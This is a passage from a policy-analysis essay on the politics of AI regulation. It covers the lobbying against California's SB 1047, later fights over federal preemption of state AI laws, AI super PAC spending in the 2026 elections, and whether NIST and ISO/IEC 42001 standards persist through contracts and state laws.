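Investors recruited much of the opposition. In June the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI development," and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, also campaigned against it. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said he had not expected such a large counteroffensive. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* that venture capitalists had activated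 a network of AI companies. The list of opponents is consistent with his account, since roughly 130 of the 159 were individual companies, mostly startups, and many were backed by Y Combinator.

The three-to-one ratio is a poor measure of either side's strength. A startup needs only a few minutes to sign a letter its investor has drafted. But the official list omits OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all publicly opposed the bill and could afford far more lobbying than the startups. CalMatters' longer list adds Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. It also includes businesses with no obvious connection to frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance. David Vogel described the same kind of general business solidarity in the 1970s.

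The letters changed few votes in the Senate, which approved the final version 30 to 9 on August 29. Only two senators, the Democrat Josh Becker and the Republican Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, switched to no after voting yes in May. Six of the other seven opponents had not voted in May. The Assembly had passed the bill 48 to 16 the day before the Senate vote.

### What each side stood to lose or gain

| Group | Position | What it could expect to lose or gain | Would the bill have regulated it? |
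|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against | Costs of testing and audits, possible penalties | Yes, for their largest future models |
| Anthropic | Cautiously for, after amendments | The same costs, but its rivals would have them too | Yes, for its largest future models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Against | The value of startups they had funded | No |
| Startups on the opposition list | Against | Free access to large open models | Almost none |
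| Chambers of commerce and trade groups | Nearly all against | Costs for some members, and a precedent for other states | No, only some of their members |
| AI safety groups | For | Progress on their main cause | No |
| Ironworkers' and service employees' unions | For | Little direct gain | No |
| Startups such as Imbue and Elicit | For | Public computing power, if the state paid for it | No |

James Q. Wilson's typology predicts that the few companies bearing the costs of a bill like SB 1047 will fight it. They did, but most of the registered opponents would have had no new duties under the bill and worried instead about their suppliers. A startup that builds on a free model from Meta, for example, has a lot to lose if Meta stops publishing models.

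Hardly any of the bill's supporters had money at stake. The list of supporters included no insurer, accounting firm or trial lawyers' association, although the bill would have required annual audits. The closest thing to an audit lobby was ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. The one company on CalMatters' list with "insurance" in its name, a claims administrator, opposed the bill.

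Wiener tried to give startups a reason to support the bill. It included CalCompute, a public computing cluster that startups could have used and that later reappeared in SB 53. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised this part. But CalCompute depended on a future budget, and the state faced a deficit of tens of billions of dollars. An earlier version would also have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices, so that small customers got the same terms as large ones. The legislature's summary of the final bill does not include that rule. Startups expected immediate losses from the bill, while any gains would have come later.

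### Why opponents objected

Open-source developers had the most specific complaint, which concerned modified copies of their models. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Under the version of the bill described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a modified copy counted as a derivative of the original model unless the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 percent of the threshold for a new model. The original developer's safety plan had to address the risks of these copies, including those the developer would never see.

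In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition said SB 1047 would make developers "automatically liable" for what others did, and compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. That was wrong, because the final bill required reasonable care and did not make developers responsible for every harm. But the fear had some basis, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published, so a court might have decided that the only reasonable precaution was not to publish them.

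The committee answered a related fear by pointing out that developers would need to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It also stressed that only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, still objected to "a small unelected board" enforcing vague standards that could change overnight.

Some critics accepted the bill's aims. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face agreed that developers should be more accountable, but told Goldman that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of the field, because public bodies, charities and groups of researchers may also train the models it covered. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wanted laws against particular harms, such as fake pornography made without the subject's consent. The Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction" and argued that the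 rules would entrench the largest developers.

The California Chamber's coalition also wanted a national approach. It told legislators in August that the federal government was already acting, citing Executive Order 14110 and draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, had already used the same order to argue for the bill. He said most companies were testing their models to comply with the order, and SB 1047 would make that testing law instead of leaving it to "an executive order that's rescindable by some future administration." Trump revoked the order five months after the Chamber cited it.

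### What the amendments won

Wiener made large concessions in August. He removed the threat of perjury charges from developers' statements of compliance and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers. State officials had estimated that the division and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The amendments kept a board to approve regulations, but the bill lost one of its few potential defenders, the division's staff, whose careers would have been tied to the law.

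In response to the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that regulation of this kind was premature. Elon Musk gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement. But none of the organizations that had registered against it in April left the opposition, and the California Chamber's coalition wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it.

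Hendrycks had predicted that venture capitalists would oppose the bill whatever it contained. If he was right, sponsors who weaken a bill to win over its opponents may be wasting their time. The record gives this view some support, but many startups had joined the campaign while the bill was stricter, and some may have stayed on because withdrawing a letter takes more effort than leaving it on file. The milder SB 53 also faced business opposition a year later, though the governor signed it. Other technology bills had similar trouble in 2024. A bill to fine social media companies for harming children passed early votes unanimously, but Senate amendments close to Meta's recommendations weakened it so much that its author withdrew it.

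In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. The California Chamber had also criticized the threshold in its letter, but Newsom did not repeat the opponents' argument about liability. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress had predicted the veto because the governor saw technology companies as the "crown jewel" of California's economy. That view would have given Newsom a reason to listen to the industry even without the 159 listed opponents, so it is hard to know how much the campaign mattered.

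Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had received 30 and 48, so supporters needed six more votes in the Assembly, where 15 members had not voted. The legislature did not attempt an override, which was normal for California, where it had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

### Reacting to a law that never took effect

Strictly speaking, SB 1047 produced no policy feedback because it never became law, so no startup lost access to a model and no developer paid a fine under it. Opponents acted on what they expected the law to do, which is anticipatory countermobilization. Such expectations can be wrong, so a bill may provoke more opposition than the same law would after a few uneventful years. Or opponents may correctly see that a law will be harder to remove later, and try to stop it before it passes.

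The best-known statement of this second strategy is a Republican memo about President Bill Clinton's plan for universal health insurance. Time dates the memo to December 2, 1993. Its author, William Kristol, ran the Project for the Republican Future, a new group founded to shape the party's agenda. Kristol urged Republicans not to bargain for a "least bad" version. He warned that passing the plan in any form would probably make it permanent and would restore the Democrats' reputation as the "generous protector" of the middle class. He expected any damage to medical care to take years to appear, so Democrats would benefit first. Kristol was describing self-reinforcing feedback and using it as a reason to act early. Pierson published *When Effect Becomes Cause* the same year.

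In one poll, 79 percent of Americans thought the health system needed fundamental change or complete rebuilding, but in another, 80 percent were satisfied with their own care. Kristol therefore advised Republicans to ask what the plan would do to people's relationships with their own doctors. In January, Kristol (1994) repeated the case for a strong counteroffensive in *How to Oppose the Health Plan*.

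The plan died in Congress that year, but the memo's influence is easy to exaggerate. The plan was already in trouble before the memo appeared, according to The American Prospect (2009). In one series of polls, its lead had fallen from 32 points in September 1993 to three in mid-November. Money may have mattered more than the memo. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Scuttling HillaryCare with Faxed Memos* reports that Kristol raised $1.3 million from foundations and donors to fight the plan.

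Like Kristol, SB 1047's opponents refused to settle for a milder bill, but for a different reason. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "set a precedent for other states." It is hard to find an opponent who argued, as Kristol had about Clinton's health plan, that the law would become too popular to repeal. Clinton's plan promised coverage to tens of millions of people, whereas a testing rule gives people no benefit they would notice losing.

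Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms describe laws already in force, so they only partly fit SB 1047. The first involves losses that organized interests did not foresee, but SB 1047's opponents foresaw losses early and sometimes exaggerated them. Leah Stokes found that uncertainty about clean-energy laws led companies to let them pass. In California, uncertainty had the opposite effect because startups assumed the worst about a vague standard, possibly because investors were watching the bill closely and could warn hundreds of companies at once.

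Loss aversion fits better, since startups already had free models and fought to keep them. But Jacobs and Weaver also expect an opposition party to exploit such fears, and most of the politicians who mattered here were Democrats, including Wiener, Newsom, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, and Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." There is also little sign of fear among voters. In a California Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the vast majority of Californians supported the bill.

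The growth of alternatives fits the case best. Companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and federal officials were writing guidance, so legislators could vote no without seeming to oppose safety. Newsom's veto message also cited the AI Safety Institute's work.

In his later book *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or threaten arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Many programmers are strongly attached to publishing models freely, which helps explain why they cared about a bill that did not regulate them. Overreach also played a part. Kohler and Klaus think the bill drew so much opposition partly because its first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language. Patashnik also attributes much of today's backlash to polarization between the parties, but the fight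 over SB 1047 mostly divided Democrats and AI researchers among themselves.

### What lasted after the veto

On August 25, 2025, almost eleven months after the veto, technology investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The network had $100 million in backing. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) names its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

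Some of the same people were involved in both fights. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 and helped launch the network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Their combined $25 million was about half of the $50.8 million reported in January 2026. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but Brockman and his wife gave their own money.

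The idea that SB 1047 caused any of this is a guess. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a different motive, saying that the success of Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, emboldened the founders. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors, so it already knew how to run this kind of campaign. A more recent provocation than the California bill came eight weeks before the launch, when the Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, leaving the industry exposed to new laws in every state. The fight over SB 1047 may have shown investors how quickly they could mobilize startups, but they would have had good reasons to create the network without it.

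The supporters kept working together too. Encode and Economic Security California Action went on to sponsor SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project, and the governor signed it. Calvin moved from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Encode. After the 2024 session, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action had told Pluribus News that it was "a huge learning year for everyone." For SB 53, the sponsors also recruited the state labor federation and the University of California, neither of which had been on the earlier list.

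The fight over SB 1047 did not give the bill's supporters a new source of money. Encode and its partners are advocacy groups that still depend on donors. Because the bill never took effect, no auditor earned a fee from it and no one got a state job enforcing it.

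## Who defended state AI laws against federal override

Since the veto of SB 1047, a much larger coalition than the one that supported that bill has defended state AI laws against preemption, which is federal law overriding state law. Republican leaders in Congress, the White House and a bipartisan pair of House members all proposed some form of preemption in 2025 and 2026, and Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. But most state AI laws and most of the coalition's members have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

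### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

| Who objected | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Their power to enforce consumer laws |
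| 17 Republican governors | State authority, including laws they had already signed |
| Parents' and child safety groups | Laws on chatbots and online harm to children |
| Unions | Limits on AI in hiring, management and driving |
| Musicians and actors | Laws against AI copies of their voices and faces |
| AI safety groups | The chance to pass laws on catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic | State transparency rules, at least until a federal one existed |

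Tennessee's ELVIS Act is the best example of a law in force that helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Since July 2024 it has protected people's voices against unauthorized AI imitation, which matters a great deal to Nashville's music industry. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a five-year ban with exemptions for child safety and likeness laws. After critics said the exemptions were too weak, she abandoned the deal and co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

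Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the final count suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, they had little to gain by voting to keep the ban, and even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

The vote also cannot be policy feedback from a frontier safety law, because no state had one in force. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, after the vote, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Safety groups were defending the states' freedom to pass such laws, and they needed allies who cared about other issues.

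### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but left it out after state officials and some members of their own party objected.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and it threatened some of the states' broadband money. It also called for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The exceptions did not include frontier safety laws, perhaps because the White House judged that they had weaker defenders.

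An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt them since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The White House also pressed individual legislators. In early 2026 it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia instead campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won a state Senate race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Defying the president on AI did not end his political career, though one race in one state is limited evidence.

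### How the House bills divided the coalition

The House proposals of 2026 were a harder test because they offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the draft would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce. State laws on companion chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

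The sponsors argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a framework could outlast changes of administration only if both parties had written it.

Opponents of preemption in the Obernolte-Trahan draft mostly focused on issues other than catastrophic risk. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) did not mention catastrophic risk. It objected that the draft did nothing about discrimination, fraud, AI companions or deepfakes. The draft would still have let states regulate many of those problems, since they arise from how people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on frontier safety, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but it defended the states by citing their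 laws on child safety and consumer protection.

The sponsors narrowed the override in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The override would now cover only the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates, and would leave states free to legislate on children, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to back the bill, according to Lori Trahan's office. Encode, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the new version "meaningfully better." Groups that promote AI auditing also praised it, though all these statements come from a list that Trahan's office compiled.

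Much of the opposition faded once the bill spared other state laws, even though it still targeted state rules on catastrophic risk. Those rules were evidently not Public Knowledge's main concern. Encode probably had different reasons. The bill's audits and emergency powers go beyond anything in SB 53, so a safety group could reasonably give up the state law to get them.

Such a trade is risky if state duties end before federal ones begin. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI warns that the override would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The bill would also give large developers at least a year to publish their first safety frameworks, which California already requires.

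Developers have also been adapting to the state laws. On June 2, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company that has already prepared for California's rules has less to fear from a national version of them. This is some evidence of self-reinforcing feedback, but the feedback protects the content of the rules more than the states' power to strengthen them.

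Senate negotiators were working on their own bill by September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would create a duty to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Revised plans in November 2026 would have kept state laws that were stronger than the federal standard. That would address ARI's complaint that the June draft made the federal standard a maximum rather than a minimum, but developers would lose the single national rule many of them wanted.

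### What the super PACs got for their money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which technology investors launched in 2025, wanted light regulation and one national standard that would override state laws. Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

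Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary in June.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear verdict on the RAISE Act. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate, which Encode's Nathan Calvin took as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that such groups mainly wanted to send other candidates a message about regulation.

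Shortly after the New York primary, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 decided primaries, and Public First's had won 10 of 11. But a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

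The AI networks did less well in competitive races. This table uses results from Sataua and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million together with a pro-data-center group | | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | For Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won |
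| Montana 1st District | For Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | For Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000 in the primary | | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | | Against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | | For Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | | For Pete Ricketts (R), about $270,000 in the primary | Ricketts won |

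Leading the Future's side won one of these four races and Public First's side won two of four. The table is incomplete, and most of the sums are too small to have decided a congressional race.

By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

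Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centers helped them, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says AI was rarely the headline campaign issue. A president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm anyway, so the result is not a mandate for any particular AI law.

### Anthropic's role in Public First

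Public First is the closest thing state frontier AI laws have to a well-funded defender, and most of its money comes from Anthropic, a company those laws regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. WYSU (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the group as one that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." This wording leaves room for Anthropic to accept an override if it considers the federal safeguards adequate.

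Anthropic said its gift could not pay for election campaigns. In May the source of the affiliated super PACs' money was still undisclosed, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, and the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, but that would cover only a small part of what it spent on Bores. Even a restricted gift can help a campaign indirectly by paying for work that would otherwise use other donors' money.

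Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would benefit it. This is plausible, because a large developer can gain from a law that requires what it already does. But Anthropic could also be sincerely worried about the competitive pressure it cited when it supported SB 53.

Neither motive came from a law in force. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, two years before California required one. Its money does help defend state laws, but a single company can withdraw it. Insurers or auditors whose income depended on the laws would be less likely to all stop defending them at once.

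### Laws in force or anger at AI

Polls show broad support for regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Pew reported the same year that 58 percent worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI, while 21 percent worried more about it going too far.

A senator cannot learn from these answers how many people would change their vote over the issue, or whether they would rather have rules from their state or from Congress. Probably few voters have heard of California's SB 53, so their support for regulation in general may not help it. These polls also cannot show whether a law created the support. To test that, researchers could track opinion in states with and without frontier AI laws, as they did with Medicaid expansion, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

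Ballot measures are better evidence of what people will act on. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews mocked the industry's support for Graham with the nickname "Data Center Darline" and won. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people hated the data center buildout and feared for their jobs.

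Most of the defense of state laws therefore seems to come from general anger at AI and older interests in children, work and state authority. The ELVIS Act is the main exception. Frontier laws have given OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a text to copy, but they have not yet produced a new group that depends on them.

General anger still helped by making preemption risky for both parties while the frontier laws were new, but it gave those laws less protection inside the states. New York softened the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed the preemption order, and Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. A governor can also satisfy voters angry about data centers by blocking data centers, without keeping any rules on how developers test their models.

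## Whether AI standards survive in contracts after political support ends

Public anger at AI helped protect state laws from Congress, but a safeguard in a private contract does not depend on voters. A hospital that requires its AI supplier to test its products can keep doing so under any president. If enough companies did this, some practices that government officials promoted in 2023 and 2024 could continue after those officials left office, even if nobody defended them in public.

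The best-known candidates, both voluntary and published in 2023, are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization.

### How guidance becomes an obligation

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot. Its contract requires the supplier to manage risks in line with the NIST framework and to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier built the chatbot on another company's model, so it asks that company for similar promises. An outside auditor checks the supplier every year. If the supplier stops following the standards, the bank can end the contract or sue.

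Contractual AI standards get weaker further up the supply chain. A small supplier can rarely negotiate with a frontier developer, which offers most customers the same terms. The companies whose conduct matters most for catastrophic risk are therefore the hardest to bind through contracts.

Standards can also matter in lawsuits by people who never signed the contract. A person suing for negligence can cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and the company can cite its compliance in reply, but neither argument settles the case. In a 1932 decision about two tugboats whose barges sank in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radios, even though most of the industry did not provide them either. Legislators can give a standard more weight by creating a safe harbor, which protects companies that follow it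 from some liability.

NIST's older cybersecurity framework is an encouraging precedent. Barack Obama ordered it in 2013, and Donald Trump told federal agencies to use it in 2017. In 2018, Ohio gave companies that followed it, or certain similar standards, a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches. But companies want protection from hackers whoever is president, so this precedent is weaker for safeguards that mostly benefit other people.

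### The NIST framework under two presidents

In the last weeks of Trump's first term, Congress passed a defense law that told NIST to write the AI framework. NIST spent 18 months on it and worked with more than 240 organizations, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework recommends that organizations assign responsibility for AI risks, work out what could go wrong with each system, test for those problems and deal with what they find. It sets no passing score and forbids nothing, so it is easy to cite in a contract, but a breach is hard to prove.

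Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect the framework, because it came from a statute and was older than the order. The order had commissioned a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024. The profile covers 12 kinds of risk, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and it also remained in use.

The Trump administration then used its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a revised version is in progress. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency renamed and updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with plans for a version for critical infrastructure.

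The deletions would change some of the framework's substance. Version 1.0 includes guidance for organizations to assess the environmental effects of training models and to prioritize diversity and inclusion in managing AI risk. But the instructions do not target the framework's basic method or the profile's material on weapons and hacking.

The effect on a contract depends on how it cites the framework. A clause that names version 1.0 keeps the old text, while one that refers to "the latest version" will change when NIST publishes a new one. The September 2026 order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" adds a smaller problem. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey writes that the order complicates companies' governance programs but leaves legal definitions alone for now. If NIST renames the framework, contracts that cite the old title may need amending, though a court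 would probably recognize the renamed framework as the same document.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to have policies, named people in charge, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI systems. Two international standards bodies based in Geneva published it in December 2023, so no American official acting alone can revoke or rewrite it.

Companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year in between, according to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025). Certifiers therefore earn fees from AI audits that no American law requires, and will keep earning them as long as customers value the certificate.

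Reliable counts of how many organizations use either standard are hard to find. NIST does not certify users of its framework, so it has no register of them. ISO surveys certificates every year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's chart of the results, lists 16 standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, with 96,709 certificates, but not ISO/IEC 42001. That standard was only about a year old at the time, so its absence is weak evidence of how popular it has become.

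Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024. It passed its first follow-up audit with no findings a year later, ten months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025. These companies evidently did not need Biden's order to keep their certificates, but they sell to businesses around the world, so demand from foreign customers may explain their decision better than American buyers' habits.

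### State laws that cite the standards

| Law | What it does with the standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Judges companies' risk programs partly by them, and includes them in a legal defense | Replaced by an act that mentions neither |
| Texas, 2025 | Protects some companies that follow NIST's profile or a similar framework and find their own violations | In force since January |
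| Montana, 2025 | Tells operators of critical infrastructure to consider them when writing a risk policy for AI that controls a facility | In force |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Makes large frontier developers describe how they use national and international standards | In force since January |

Colorado gave AI standards the most weight. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies using AI for the decisions it covered to have a risk program that was reasonable in light of the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also gave a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation, if they otherwise followed a recognized framework.

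The replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, removed the duty of care, the risk program, the yearly assessments and the framework-based defense, and instead gave companies 60 days to fix a violation, according to the line-by-line comparison of the two acts in *SB 189* (Rice, 2026). The attorney general had said the state would not enforce the old act until it had finished writing the act's rules, so companies had little chance to learn how valuable the defense was.

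A safe harbor gives a company a reason to follow a standard only while the company faces liability. Companies that had prepared for Colorado's law lost a defense, but they also lost the duty that made it useful, so they had little reason to object.

The new act may still improve some contracts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* generally voids clauses that make a developer or its customer cover liability for the other's unlawful discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. A developer that cannot pass this liability to its customers has more reason to test for discrimination, with or without a reference to NIST.

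Texas moved in the opposite direction from Colorado. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the Generative AI Profile. Under the act, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the profile or another recognized framework. A violation that the company cannot fix could otherwise cost it up to $200,000.

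However, the act gives companies only a weak reason to follow the profile. Most of its prohibitions cover intentional misconduct, such as building AI to encourage suicide, which few companies expect to commit. A company that follows no framework can get the same protection by discovering the violation through its own testing or a complaint. Because the act cites the profile's "most recent version," NIST can change, without a vote in Texas, what Texas companies must do to qualify.

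The Texas provision appears safe for now, since the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. The greater threat in 2025 was federal. In its signing message, the Texas Office of the Governor warned that Congress might stop states from enforcing such laws. The Senate rejected that proposal nine days later.

### Why banks kept their controls

Banks had rules for computer models long before chatbots. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The agencies told banks to list their models, test them and have people who had not built them challenge the results. A 1974 law also requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down, which is difficult if nobody understands the model that made the decision.

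When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the analyst Alenka Grealish expected little effect on banks because other rules still bound them. Jennifer Everett, a lawyer, advised banks to keep building their AI governance committees, partly because customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Both spoke to American Banker for *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?* The author Kate O'Neill also told American Banker that AI safety pages at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had disappeared, but said the banks might have been updating them.

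In April 2026, nonbinding guidance replaced the 2011 guidance behind these practices, according to the *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) from Data Science & Engineering Experts, a consulting firm that sells advice on the subject. The guide adds that no financial regulator has adopted the NIST framework as a rule. Banks can use it to organize their controls, but examiners do not require it.

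The new model guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. OCC (2026) gave examiners a separate framework for these in autumn 2026, with 16 areas to consider, including testing, outside vendors and internal audits. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, but it calls the considerations "illustrative" and does not ask banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

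Banks kept their AI controls largely because examiners kept visiting and old statutes stayed in force, so the banking case doesn't show that contracts alone can preserve AI standards. Banks do pass some of these requirements to their vendors by contract. But a software company has much less reason to keep the same practices if neither it nor its customers have an examiner.

### What became of the companies' promises

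Neither customers nor examiners enforced the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. By mid-2024, 16 companies had signed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signers, came last with 13 percent. The average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

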